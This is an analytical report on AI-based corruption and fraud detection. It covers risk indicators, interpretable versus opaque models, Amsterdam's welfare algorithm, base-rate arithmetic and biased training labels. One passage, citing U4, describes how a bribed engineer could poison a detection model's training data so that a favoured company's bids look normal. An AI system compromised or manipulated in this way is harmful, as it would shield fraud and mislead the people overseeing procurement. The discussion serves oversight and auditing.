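How much disclosure helps a fraudster depends on the indicator. Some of the State Audit Service's 35 indicators were breaches of procedure in themselves. A buyer who avoids a flag for missing documents by uploading them has done what the rules require, so publishing that indicator does little to hinder the auditors. Other indicators are only signs of wrongdoing. Bidders who learn that regulators compare their IP addresses can submit their bids from different networks and go on colluding. Even the shared typing errors in Hefei may be a short-lived clue. *AI评标，如何守住裁量边界* (吉, 2026), a report on AI bid evaluation in Zhejiang,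 raises the possibility that bidders will study a system's preferences and use AI to write bids that suit it.

An agency can keep the reasons for a flag secret from bidders and still give them in full to a court or an audit office. The agency has to save those reasons when the system raises the flag, because a model that keeps learning may no longer produce the same result a year later. 吕 recommends keeping a clear record of the data and calculations behind each warning so that people can check it.

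Explaining a single flag also reveals less than disclosing the whole model. Open Contracting Partnership's *How do you build a network of citizen corruption fighters?* describes how Ukrainian groups select a risky tender, check it, and record either a type of violation from a standard catalogue or that they found none. They then usually contact the buyer, who can respond to a specific complaint without knowing how the algorithm found the tender. A firm that bids hundreds of times could still work out some of the triggers from the complaints it receives, so this only partly protects the model.

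### Measuring whether disclosure weakens a tool

Researchers could measure whether disclosing the criteria helps fraudsters evade detection, which is disputed. *The potential use of AI in public procurement processes in CEE*, an overview by the law firm CMS, asserts that fraudsters easily adapted to Ukraine's 35 indicators. To justify secrecy, an agency would need evidence that disclosed criteria lose their predictive power faster than secret ones.

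A fall in precision would not be enough. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 tenders are rigged. A newly published indicator flags 100 tenders, 60 of them rigged, for a precision of 60%. Two years later it flags 50, 20 of them rigged, for a precision of 40%. Random audits of other tenders could reveal either of two situations.

| | Rigged tenders per 1,000 | Share of rigged tenders flagged | Precision ÷ base rate |
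|---|---|---|---|
| When published | 100 | 60% | 60% ÷ 10% = 6 |
| Two years later, if fraudsters evade it | 100 | 20% | 40% ÷ 10% = 4 |
| Two years later, if publication deters them | 40 | 50% | 40% ÷ 4% = 10 |

The last column shows how much more likely a flagged tender is to be rigged than an average one. In the evasion case, rigging is as common as before, but the indicator has become worse at finding it. In the deterrence case, precision has fallen only because publication has made rigging rarer, as an anti-corruption agency would hope. Without the random audits, the two cases would look identical.

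The agency would also need a comparison group, because any model loses accuracy as markets and procurement rules change. It could take indicators that initially performed equally well, publish a random half, and track both halves for several years. A faster decline in the published half would support secrecy for that type of indicator. If both halves declined at the same rate, the agency would do better to update its model more often than to hide it. Until someone runs such a test, the evasion argument is a good reason to withhold the exact triggers for indicators that are only traces of wrongdoing, but not to withhold everything from everyone.

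### When the reviewer can be bought

Treating a flag as a lead assumes that someone honest will follow it up, but in the "corruption trap" that Köbis and colleagues describe, there may be no such person. Their case for leaving humans out of the loop also rests on consistency, because an algorithm decides the same way regardless of fatigue or time pressure, whereas a reviewer can give in to a bribe or a threat.

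In the Jiangshan tender, the expert evaluators were the human safeguard against favouritism, and investigators found that someone had interfered with their work. Hiding bidders' names does not always help. Wang Conghu points out that fields such as broadcasting equipment and advanced medical devices have few qualified evaluators, who may recognise a company from its technical specifications.

But the Jiangshan case also shows how people can help when they answer to a different body from the one that ran the tender. The system detected the suspicious score, and a separate commission chose to pursue it. If the commission had also been corrupt, it could have ignored the warning. A fully automatic system would not have solved that problem, because software cannot question a businessman about a payment.

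Removing reviewers also moves the opportunity for bribery to whoever controls the software. U4 warns that someone could deliberately tamper with the data a model learns from, known as data poisoning, and that a compromised system could misclassify cases on a large scale before anyone realises. A bribed engineer might make every bid from a favoured company look normal, rather than burying one file at a time as a bribed reviewer can. Köbis and colleagues themselves accept that giving AI more autonomy removes established checks and balances and makes false accusations more likely.

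It is more practical to make reviewers harder to corrupt. In Zhejiang, pairs of experts prepared training data for an AI system that assists with water-project tenders. The two experts in each pair could not see each other's answers, and a third settled any disagreement. Each saw only a random selection of the scoring points, so bribing one of them would have achieved little. The new AI-based version of the Dozorro portal gave civil society representatives the final decision on flagged tenders, according to Transparency International Ukraine's (2018) launch announcement. Buyers have less power over these representatives than over their own staff, although outsiders can also have political loyalties or take money.

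Agencies can also log what reviewers do. 新华网's *AI+“双盲”，企业点赞“很阳光* (2026) describes a system in Shijiazhuang, in northern China, in which AI first checks bidders' qualifications and experts can change its conclusions. The system records every step so that others can trace it later. A similar log for corruption flags would show who dismissed a warning and when, which would make it riskier to dismiss one to protect a friend.

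Logs can also put pressure on honest reviewers. Zhejiang's system alerts experts whose scores depart from the AI's assessment, and officials can include large deviations in the experts' supervision and credit records. In one pilot, the average deviation fell by more than 75%, to 5.1%. Closer agreement leaves less room for favouritism, but the pressure to agree also gives an expert who thinks the AI is wrong a reason to stay quiet. 吉 cites an engineer's warning that such systems may undervalue innovative designs that fall outside their historical data. An expert who rightly gives such a design a high score will look much the same in the log as the evaluators in Jiangshan. Auditors should therefore read the reviewers' reasons as well as count their disagreements with the AI.

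## The case for interpretable models only, or for no scoring of people at all

The positions described so far let an agency use an opaque model as long as someone explains its flags or checks them before they do harm. Some critics think this is too permissive. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants agencies to instead use models that people can read. Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human review can make a bad tool look safe. Campaigners against individual crime prediction don't want the state to score people at all, however good the model is.

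### Explanations that describe a different model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) notes that post-hoc explanations usually come from a second, simpler model built to imitate the opaque one. If the imitation were perfect, the agency could use it and discard the original. Since the agency keeps the original, the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and a person reading it cannot tell which.

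An explanation can also predict a model's flags well and still give the wrong reason for them. Suppose an opaque model flags suppliers that have no registered employees, and most of those suppliers are less than a year old. A post-hoc explanation might be that the model flags new firms, which would match its output most of the time. A new firm contesting its flag would then send evidence of its owners' long experience, when the model had flagged it for having no registered employees. An investigator who trusted the explanation would also look into the firm's age instead of its staffing.

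Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks they may have been mistaken. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that approximates COMPAS can rely on race even if COMPAS does not.

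Opaque scores are also hard to combine with facts from outside the database. If an investigator learns that a flagged official inherited money last year, suspicion should fall, unless the score already accounts for the inheritance. With a readable model, the investigator could check whether it does.

### How much accuracy an agency would lose

Agencies usually accept opaque models because they expect better predictions. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least for structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as a supplier's age or number of bids). She argues that on well-prepared data of this kind, neural networks and large combinations of decision trees often do no better than a regression or a short list of rules. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models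 and correcting errors in the data brought larger gains.

She makes the same point with COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using data from Broward County, Florida, a program called CORELS produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. A short model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

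CORELS chooses its rules by making this sum as small as possible:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule added to the model. With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. An anti-corruption agency using this method would have to decide openly how much accuracy to give up for a model that officials could read.

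Research on corruption only partly supports Rudin. A 2022 study by García Rodríguez and colleagues, summarised by U4, compared many methods on bid-rigging data from Brazil, Italy, Japan, Switzerland and the United States. Three methods that combine decision trees performed best overall. The neural networks brought no advantage, as Rudin would expect, but the linear models were not the best either, and they had also failed on Ash and colleagues' Brazilian municipal accounts. Linear models are only one kind of interpretable model, so a carefully built list of rules might still have done well in both studies.

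Other results are more favourable to interpretable models. When Gallego and colleagues predicted trouble with public contracts in Colombia, a few of their roughly 300 features provided most of the predictive power, including contract size and duration. DATACROSS, a European project that looks for anomalies in the ownership of 56 million companies, tested logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and turns the total into a probability. According to U4, it correctly predicted 83.3% of sanctions on companies. A readable model can therefore find known offenders, although this figure does not measure how many other companies it would have flagged.

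Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) would require whoever deploys a black box to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be allowed. Rudin also offers a weaker rule, which would require an organisation introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Given the mixed results, the weaker rule seems a better fit for anti-corruption work. An agency would at least have a figure for the accuracy it expects to gain by using a black box.

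Even the weaker rule requires skilled analysts. Rudin replies that their time costs less than a flawed model, but an agency that cannot recruit them does not have that option. She also dismisses the argument for secrecy too quickly. She argues that people can game only a badly designed model, because improving a credit score, for example, should mean becoming more creditworthy. This holds for indicators that are breaches in themselves, but not for those that are only traces of wrongdoing.

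### Which models are in use

The effect of Rudin's rule would depend on which models agencies and researchers use now, and U4 seems to give two answers. It reports that tools aimed at officeholders and firms typically use relatively interpretable models, such as random forests and simple regressions. Yet it argues for stricter safeguards partly because less explainable models are more common in detection than in prevention.

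Both statements can be true, because U4 counts satellite tools as detection. Programs that search for illegal mines, cleared forest or untracked fishing vessels typically use convolutional neural networks, which are designed for images. These programs make detection as a category look more opaque, but most of them flag locations rather than named people or firms.

However, U4's own examples show little difference between detection and prevention tools in their use of neural networks. Five of the 13 detection tools in its annex use neural networks at least in part, and two of those five do not name anyone. Four of the 14 prevention examples use them, or six counting two projects built on large language models. These lists are illustrative and not complete, but they give no reason to think that tools that name people are especially likely to be complex.

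Some of the opacity comes from secrecy rather than complexity. Rudin separates models that are too complicated to understand from those whose owners won't disclose them. COMPAS is in the second group, since its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. The table applies her distinction to five tools, including SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to look for welfare fraud.

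| Tool | What it flags | Model | Why outsiders cannot follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian declaration check | Officials | Fixed risk indicators, with machine learning planned | Secrecy |
| SyRI | Individuals and neighbourhoods | Machine learning, details undisclosed | Secrecy |
| Cartel detector by Huber and Imhof | Firms | Convolutional neural network | Complexity |
| Supplier check by Wacker and colleagues | Firms | Convolutional neural network | Complexity |
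| DATACROSS | Companies | Regression, decision trees, random forests and others | Complexity, where it combines many trees |

An interpretable model would be little help to an Armenian official if the rule that flagged them was simple but confidential. For other tools, Rudin's standard would be stricter than U4's account suggests, because she counts random forests among the complex models that simpler ones can often replace.

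Some opaque tools produce output that a reviewer can check directly, without an explanation, such as the Street View pictures of suppliers' addresses or the matching passages in the Hefei bids. Rudin's argument is much stronger against tools that give only a score.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built an interpretable model to screen welfare applicants, added safeguards, and abandoned the model after a live trial. The fullest account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and had the city run tests on the data.

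City staff had always picked doubtful applications for investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Smart Check was supposed to take over this selection, reducing the number of investigations while increasing the share that found a problem. It was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up, so staff could see how much each fact raised or lowered a score. It used 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded gender or ethnic background, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

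*Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, describes three steps that employees took after the tool flagged a case. One employee checked whether the case deserved an investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. The city also prepared work instructions and training to prevent automation bias.

Before the model affected anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version:

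| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch applicants, yet a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. If one group has more applications that need investigating, no adjustment to an imperfect model can make all these measures equal. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

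It did this by giving more weight in training to Western applicants' past cases that had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants' past cases that had not, and less weight to the rest. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem hardly improved. The city announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the model.

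An interpretable design could not have prevented this. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", although staff had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed the excess of flags, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The labels also came from earlier investigations, in which the city admitted that staff had interpreted the criteria subjectively. Someone reading the model could see how much an applicant's assets added to a score, but not whether the people who labelled the training cases had judged them fairly. The city discovered the bias by counting errors for each group, a method that is just as easy to use on a black-box model.

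Smart Check is therefore evidence against relying on interpretability alone. The published results don't include a black box, so they don't show that one would have done better. They also leave out how many flags the first reviewer dismissed, so it is unclear whether the human checks worked.

The case also shows the limits of public registers. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains the claim that the model selects cases better than staff and treats most groups more equally than the old process did.

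### Review as a cover for bad tools

Amsterdam tested its tool and abandoned it when the results were poor. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that many governments have skipped such testing. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight, by which he means human review. He cites experiments suggesting that people do this review badly, and examines what happens when the law relies on them anyway.

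Green argues that requiring human oversight protects the tool and its buyers. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for assessing jobseekers as objective and precise. When the public grew concerned, the agency called it merely a second opinion that staff would review. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the technology had not failed, although he had admitted it was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green thinks the police chief and the companies that supplied the system were more responsible, because they had chosen to use it.

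The Detroit case is a problem for the view that a flag should be treated as a lead, because a rule saying so does not ensure that anyone follows the lead up. The police should have used the match to start an investigation, but they made an arrest on the match alone.

Green finds a deeper confusion in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if a score may not change any decision, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change decisions, the judge's discretion no longer guarantees that it is harmless. An anti-corruption agency that treats flags as leads can answer this objection better than the court did, because a flag affects only which file the agency opens first. The agency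 then has to show that flags have improved its choice of files.

Green would require an agency to justify a tool before adopting it. The agency would publish a written explanation of why the decision is suitable for an algorithm and why the algorithm is trustworthy. It would also have to provide evidence that people can oversee the tool as intended, from experiments first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use it. The agency could start using the tool only after public review and approval, and would have to monitor it afterwards.

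His test depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much individual judgement the decision needs. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of judgement, people should decide alone. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little judgement, people can leave most of the decision to it. In other cases, people should decide unless studies show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

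This test gives different results for two tools that name officials, one in Brazil and one in Armenia. Brazil's MARA would probably fail, because past convictions are a poor measure of who is corrupt and judging someone's integrity requires much discretion. Comparing an Armenian official's declaration with the property register needs little judgement, so software could do it if the registers are accurate. People would still have to decide whether the official left out a flat on purpose.

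Green also wants agencies to open their source code and training data to scrutiny, which could help fraudsters evade detection. But an agency can meet his main demand, to prove that a tool and its reviewers work, without revealing every trigger.

### Objections that accuracy cannot answer

Green rejects a general ban on algorithms as imprudent, but he supports outright bans on predictive policing and police facial recognition. He reports that critics of these tools, including European Digital Rights and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, object to injustices that more accurate predictions would not remove. Greater accuracy could even make it harder to argue against the surveillance that supplies the tools' data.

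The same objection came up in Amsterdam. Hans de Zwart, a Dutch digital-rights advocate, had informally advised the city for almost two years. Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025), in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, report that he nearly fell off his chair when he heard about the plan to have an algorithm assess every welfare application, which meant scoring people who had done nothing suspicious.

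Among corruption tools, this objection is strongest against those that, like MARA, score people by their resemblance to past offenders. The EU has banned some crime forecasts of that kind. The objection is weaker against the Armenian check, which uses a declaration the official had to submit. Public officials also hold power over others and can expect more scrutiny than a welfare applicant. These differences make a ban on all scoring of officials hard to defend, but they do not justify collecting data about an official's relatives, who hold no office.

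Opponents of scoring also doubt that it catches much. SyRI combined records, including those on work, debts, housing and benefits, to identify people at high risk of fraud. According to U4, five municipalities asked for an analysis in SyRI's first five years, but only two of the projects went ahead. U4 also reports that a newspaper found none of the system's investigations had uncovered new fraud. Two projects are too few to condemn scoring in general, and results elsewhere have been better. In Brazil, legislators' meal claims fell by about 10% after activists launched Rosie, although other causes may have contributed.

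### What officials owe one another

A different worry rests on the view that officials keep an institution honest by holding one another to account, and that much corruption is conduct nobody could justify to a colleague. For example, a planning officer who always deals with his neighbours' permits first may break no rule, so a model trained on violations will not flag him, but his colleagues can still ask him to justify how he uses his position.

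An opaque score weakens this habit in two ways. First, if a department opens a file on someone because of a score that none of its staff understand, the staff cannot explain their decision to one another or to that person. Interpretable models help if supplier contracts do not keep them secret and staff know enough to read them. Second, officials who expect software to detect misconduct may stop watching for it themselves, and may blame the computer when it makes a mistake. Even a perfectly clear model would not solve this second problem.

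This argument is compatible with scoring officials. A tool could show which posts are most exposed to pressure and need more support from colleagues, as long as officials remain responsible for investigating. The argument is weakest where corruption is worst, because colleagues who share the bribes do not want to question each other.

### People also choose their targets unfairly

If an agency stops scoring people, its staff still have to decide whose file to open, and they may follow a hunch, a grudge or an instruction from a minister. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, but he adds that the tools governments use are often full of errors and bias.

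Amsterdam is a rare case in which the bias of human caseworkers was measured. Lighthouse Reports found that they were biased too, but differently from the city's first model. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and appeared less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. The first model was more biased against vulnerable groups overall, so replacing the caseworkers with it would have increased that bias.

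A model is easier to audit than a caseworker. An auditor can run it on thousands of old applications, change one fact at a time and see how the score changes. A caseworker cannot judge the same file twice without remembering it, and may not know why it seemed suspicious. But that advantage only matters if someone does the audit. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. An untested model can apply the same bias to every case, whereas caseworkers differ from one another.

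Green points out that rejecting an algorithm does not mean keeping the existing process. For asset declarations, an agency could choose some officials at random, as Brazil did with municipalities. Random selection avoids favouritism and selective labels, but if few officials hide assets, most checks will find nothing.

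## How often a flag on a named target is wrong

Treating a flag as a tip is easier to defend if half of all flags are right than if one in fifty is. The share of flags that are right depends on how many of the people screened have done wrong (the base rate), how many of those the tool catches, and how many honest people it flags by mistake. Developers often publish figures for the last two, but nobody knows the base rate for corruption.

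### The base rate

Suppose an agency uses an AI tool to screen 100,000 officials, of whom 1% are corrupt (all numbers here are invented). The tool flags 90% of the corrupt officials and 5% of the honest ones. That is 900 of the 1,000 corrupt officials and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones, so about 85% of the flags are wrong.

The table varies the example and adds an invented hotspot model that looks for serious irregularities in 500 municipalities.

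| Screened population | Base rate | Wrongdoers caught | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 officials | 1% | 90% | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 100,000 officials | 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | Below 2% |
| 100,000 officials | 1% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 500 municipalities | 20% | 70% | 20% | 70 | 80 | 47% |

The hotspot model is much worse than the first tool for officials. It misses more wrongdoing and wrongly flags a share of honest cases four times as large, yet its precision is three times as high. The reason is easiest to see in odds:

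odds that a flag is right = odds before the flag × (share of wrongdoers flagged ÷ share of others flagged)

For the officials, the odds before a flag are 1 to 99, and a flag multiplies them by 90 ÷ 5, or 18. For the municipalities, the odds start at 1 to 4, and a flag from the hotspot model multiplies them by 70 ÷ 20, or 3.5. A flag on an official therefore raises the odds by a factor about five times larger, but the municipalities start with odds about 25 times higher. If the agency used the hotspot model's error rates on the officials, precision would fall to about 3%.

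Municipalities have a higher base rate partly because each one employs many people. If 1% of officials are corrupt and a town hall employs 50 of them, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 40% (1 − 0.99^50), assuming each official's chance of being corrupt is independent of the others'. In the Brazilian audits that Ash and colleagues used, 42% of budget years contained a severe irregularity. A flag on a town is also a weaker claim, since it can be right even if the mayor did nothing wrong.

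Flags on named people tend to have low precision when an agency screens everyone, but precision can be high when it screens only a group where corruption is more common. If the agency ran its first tool only on officials with credible complaints against them, and 20% of them were corrupt, about 82% of the flags would be right.

### What MARA learned from

U4's *Unlocking AI's potential in anti-corruption* (2025) describes MARA as a tool that ranks Brazilian civil servants by how likely they are to engage in corruption, using their career history, political affiliations and involvement in particular projects. Carvalho's master's dissertation, *Modelos Preditivos para Avaliação de Risco de Corrupção de Servidores Públicos Federais* (2015), presents a model that fits this description and is probably MARA or an early version of it. Carvalho developed the model for the Office of the Comptroller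 General, which oversees about a million active federal employees.

The office's intelligence department had few analysts, who spent much of their time on people named in complaints or caught up in large federal operations. The model was meant to help them choose targets from the whole civil service. They could then act before anyone complained, but they would also be moving their search from a group with a high base rate to one with a much lower rate.

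Carvalho took the labels from a register of civil servants expelled since 2003 and selected 5,170 whose offences met the definition of corruption in a 1992 law. The expulsions were administrative penalties rather than criminal convictions. The comparison group was a random sample of about 286,000 other employees. Carvalho calls them "not corrupt" but admits their true status is unknown.

The final model is a logistic regression with 32 terms, selected from 968 initial variables and their combinations. In the final test, it flagged 86% of the expelled employees and 19% of the others, and 82% of its flags were right. But the test set contained equal numbers from the two groups, so its base rate was 50%.

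If 1% of civil servants are corrupt, the same error rates give a precision of about 4%. In a workforce of a million, the model would correctly flag about 8,600 of the 10,000 corrupt members and wrongly flag about 191,000 other people. If 10% are corrupt, precision is still only about 33%. An agency would start with the highest scores rather than open 200,000 files. Precision is probably better among those scores, but a test that counts all flags together does not measure how much better.

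As Carvalho expected, some flags on the comparison group would be right, because the group includes corrupt employees who had not been caught. This makes little difference if corruption in the group is rare. If 1% of the group were corrupt, the corrupt employees would account for less than one of the 19 percentage points.

### Whom the tool over-flags and whom it misses

Selective labels bias a model towards flagging people who resemble those already caught. In Carvalho's model, a past warning or suspension greatly raises an employee's score, as do accounts that the federal audit court has judged irregular. Being named in an audit finding or an earlier investigation also raises it. These may be real signs of dishonesty, but they are also more common where managers and auditors look harder.

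Party membership also raises the score. The department's specialists thought that members might use political influence to sway official decisions. The same pattern would appear if investigators paid more attention to party members.

The model also misses people who rarely get caught. Its strongest rule lowers the score of anyone who has spent more than 28 years in the same post. The specialists saw these employees as settled bureaucrats, but someone who has controlled the same permits for 28 years has also had time to make sure that nobody complains. If investigators seldom catch such people, the model will score them as seldom corrupt.

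Carvalho showed the specialists the profiles with the highest and lowest scores in the test data. The person with the highest score had a warning, a suspension, audit findings and a party membership, while the person with the lowest had none of these and had been in one post for over 28 years. The specialists considered both results sensible, but this is weak evidence that the scores are right, because their expectations came partly from the same kind of past cases.

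A test on the same records cannot reveal these errors either. In another invented example, agencies A and B each employ 10,000 people, of whom 200 are corrupt. Inspectors have caught 100 of them at agency A but only 10 at agency B.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt officials | 200 | 200 |
| Corrupt officials in the records | 100 | 10 |
| All officials flagged | 500 | 20 |
| Flagged officials in the records | 90 | 5 |
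| Flagged officials who are corrupt | 140 | 10 |
| Flagged officials who are honest | 360 | 10 |

The tool caught 150 of 400 offenders, or 38%, but according to the records it caught 95 of 110, or 86%. It missed 190 corrupt officials at agency B. Only five of them are in the records, so the test counts the other 185 as correctly left unflagged. The tool also flagged honest staff at agency A 36 times as often as honest staff at agency B. This seems justified because the records list ten times as many offenders at agency A.

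Measured precision, by contrast, is too low. The records confirm only 95 of the 520 flags, or 18%, although 29% are right. An agency that tests its tool this way could therefore overestimate how many of its flags are false, while greatly underestimating how much corruption it misses. Köbis and colleagues point out that documenting and reducing such biases requires an observable ground truth, which is hard to establish for corruption.

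Tools that score firms can have the same flaw. *Evaluation of Fraud and Corruption Risks in Public Procurement*, a Brazilian presentation, describes a model covering 31,000 government suppliers. Its training labels mark the 2,289 suppliers with administrative penalties or sanctions as high risk and all the others as low risk. A firm that rigged tenders without being caught would therefore serve as an example of a low-risk supplier.

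### Learning without proof of innocence

Positive-unlabelled learning is a partial remedy. The researcher labels only the proven cases and treats everyone else as an unknown mix of guilty and innocent. The method then estimates how much of the mix resembles the proven cases.

Goryunova, Baklanov and Ianovski (2021), in *Detecting corruption in single-bidder auctions via positive-unlabelled learning*, applied it to small Russian government contracts from 2014 to 2018. The lowest bid won, but 48% of the auctions attracted only one bidder. A lone bid may mean that an official arranged the result, or only that a remote town has one supplier. Because the researchers had no proven corruption cases, they used the method in reverse. They labelled auctions with several bidders as fair and treated those with a single bidder as the unknown mixture:

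pattern in single-bidder auctions = α × pattern in fair auctions + (1 − α) × pattern in suspicious auctions

Here α is the share of single-bidder auctions that are fair. The data give only an upper limit on α. Suppose that 40% of auctions with several bidders end well below the maximum price, compared with 20% of single-bidder auctions. If more than half of the single-bidder auctions were fair, they alone would push the second figure above 20%, so α can be at most 20 ÷ 40, or one half. The method searches for the combination of features that gives the lowest limit. The features in this study included the bid's timing and price, the firm's age and any earlier dealings with the buyer.

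The limit was 46%, so the researchers classified the other 54% of single-bidder auctions as suspicious. About a quarter of the bids in single-bidder auctions had a probability above 96% of belonging to the suspicious group. In nearly all of those, the firm bid exactly the maximum price, as if it knew nobody would compete. Some firms had never dealt with the buyer before, or had been active only briefly and bid in few auctions, which suggests they were shell companies set up to win a contract. Others were established firms that could have been honest local monopolists. "Suspicious" therefore means unlike a competitive auction, and no investigation checked how many of these auctions were corrupt.

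Goryunova and colleagues acknowledge making two strong assumptions. The first is that every auction with several bidders is fair, although an official could register several sham firms to bid against one another. The second is that the labelled cases are a random sample of all fair auctions.

For a tool like MARA, the second assumption would mean that punished officials are a random sample of corrupt officials, which selective labels rule out. In the two-agency example, inspectors caught 110 of 400 corrupt officials, or 27.5%. Dividing each agency's recorded cases by that rate gives estimates of 364 corrupt officials at agency A and 36 at agency B. The total is correct, but each agency has 200. The correction would also leave the ranking of officials largely unchanged.

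A more flexible version of the method allows the chance of being caught to vary from case to case. Using 50% for agency A and 5% for agency B would give the right answer for both, but the records do not contain those rates, so someone would first have to find them another way. Carvalho tried the simpler remedy of training the model on thousands of random subsamples. This makes the estimates more stable but does not remove the bias, because each subsample contains roughly the same share of undetected offenders.

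### Published error rates

No publication from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often tools that name officials are wrong, based on investigations of the people flagged. U4's 2025 account of China's Zero Trust programme states that it identified more than 8,700 officials, but doesn't give the number who had done nothing wrong. U4 also reports that Rosie, the program that checked Brazilian legislators' expenses, is no longer active and that its evidence was often too weak for prosecutors to open a case. The flags may still have been correct, because an expense claim can be improper without being a crime.

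The table compares results for tools that flag people or firms. Several of the results predate 2025, and only Amsterdam's comes from a fresh examination of flagged cases.

| Tool | Published result | How anyone established the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Carvalho's model of civil servants | 82% of flags right, at a base rate of 50% | Past expulsions |
| Cartel detector by Huber and Imhof | 19 of 20 firms classified correctly | Known cartels |
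| DATACROS | 83.3% of sanctions predicted | Past sanctions |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | 40% of flags on Dutch and 33% on non-Dutch applicants wrong | Experts re-examined flagged applications |
| Zero Trust | More than 8,700 officials flagged | No check reported by U4 |
| Rosie | 8,276 suspicious transactions | No systematic check reported by U4 |

Amsterdam's Smart Check looked for welfare applications worth investigating, a much looser standard than proven fraud, so its figures don't measure how well it detected fraud. The published shares imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants met that standard. The tool caught about 44% of them and wrongly flagged 26% of the rest. If only 1% of applicants had met the standard and the error rates were the same, fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

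Simulated test data can make a fraud model look more accurate than it is. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) used 6.4 million simulated payments, of which 0.129% were fraudulent. The model at first scored 0.998 on a measure of precision where 1 is perfect, because the simulator had made the sender's balance match the payment almost exactly in 99% of frauds but only 21% of legitimate payments. Sharma removed the balance data that made the frauds easy to identify before comparing models.

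Real records can contain similar shortcuts. Carvalho's model raises the score of people whose highest recorded salary was below about 334 reais, an implausibly low figure for a federal employee. The low figures may reflect gaps in the payroll records of people who had already been expelled. Carvalho concedes that some of the model's narrower rules probably reflect quirks in the data.

Better figures are lacking partly because producing them has not been a priority. Odilla writes in *The Digitalisation of Anti-Corruption in Brazil* that the assessment of anti-corruption technology still lacks substantial research. Her earlier study of Brazilian AI tools found that developers worried little about bias or about making their systems auditable.

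### Investigating a random sample

An agency could measure its tool's errors by investigating a random sample of the people it flagged and another of the people it did not. The first sample would show how often a flag is wrong, and the second would show how many cases the tool misses. The investigators should not know who was flagged, because they might look harder at those people and find more. Brazil's audit lottery similarly chose towns at random, which allowed Ash and colleagues to count missed cases as well as false flags.

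Measuring precision would take relatively few investigations. In the example with 100,000 officials, investigating 300 of the 5,850 flagged people would uncover about 46 corrupt officials and give the precision to within about four percentage points.

Missed cases are harder to measure because they are rare. The tool in that example leaves 100 corrupt officials among 94,150 unflagged officials, so investigating 1,000 of the unflagged might find one or none. If the agency found none, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 unflagged officials were corrupt. That would still allow for about 280 missed cases, and the tool's catch rate could be as low as 76%.

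The agency could learn more by concentrating on places where selective labels are likely to hide wrongdoing. In the two-agency example, investigating 300 unflagged staff at each agency would find about six corrupt officials at agency B and about two at agency A. Even this small sample might show that the agency with fewer recorded offenders has more undetected ones.

Random investigations would intrude on people whom nobody suspects. The intrusion is easier to justify for checks of asset declarations, which officials already have to submit, than for searches of private bank accounts. The results would also depend on how good the investigators are. If they cannot trace bribes paid in cash, they will count some corrupt officials as honest, whether or not the tool flagged them.

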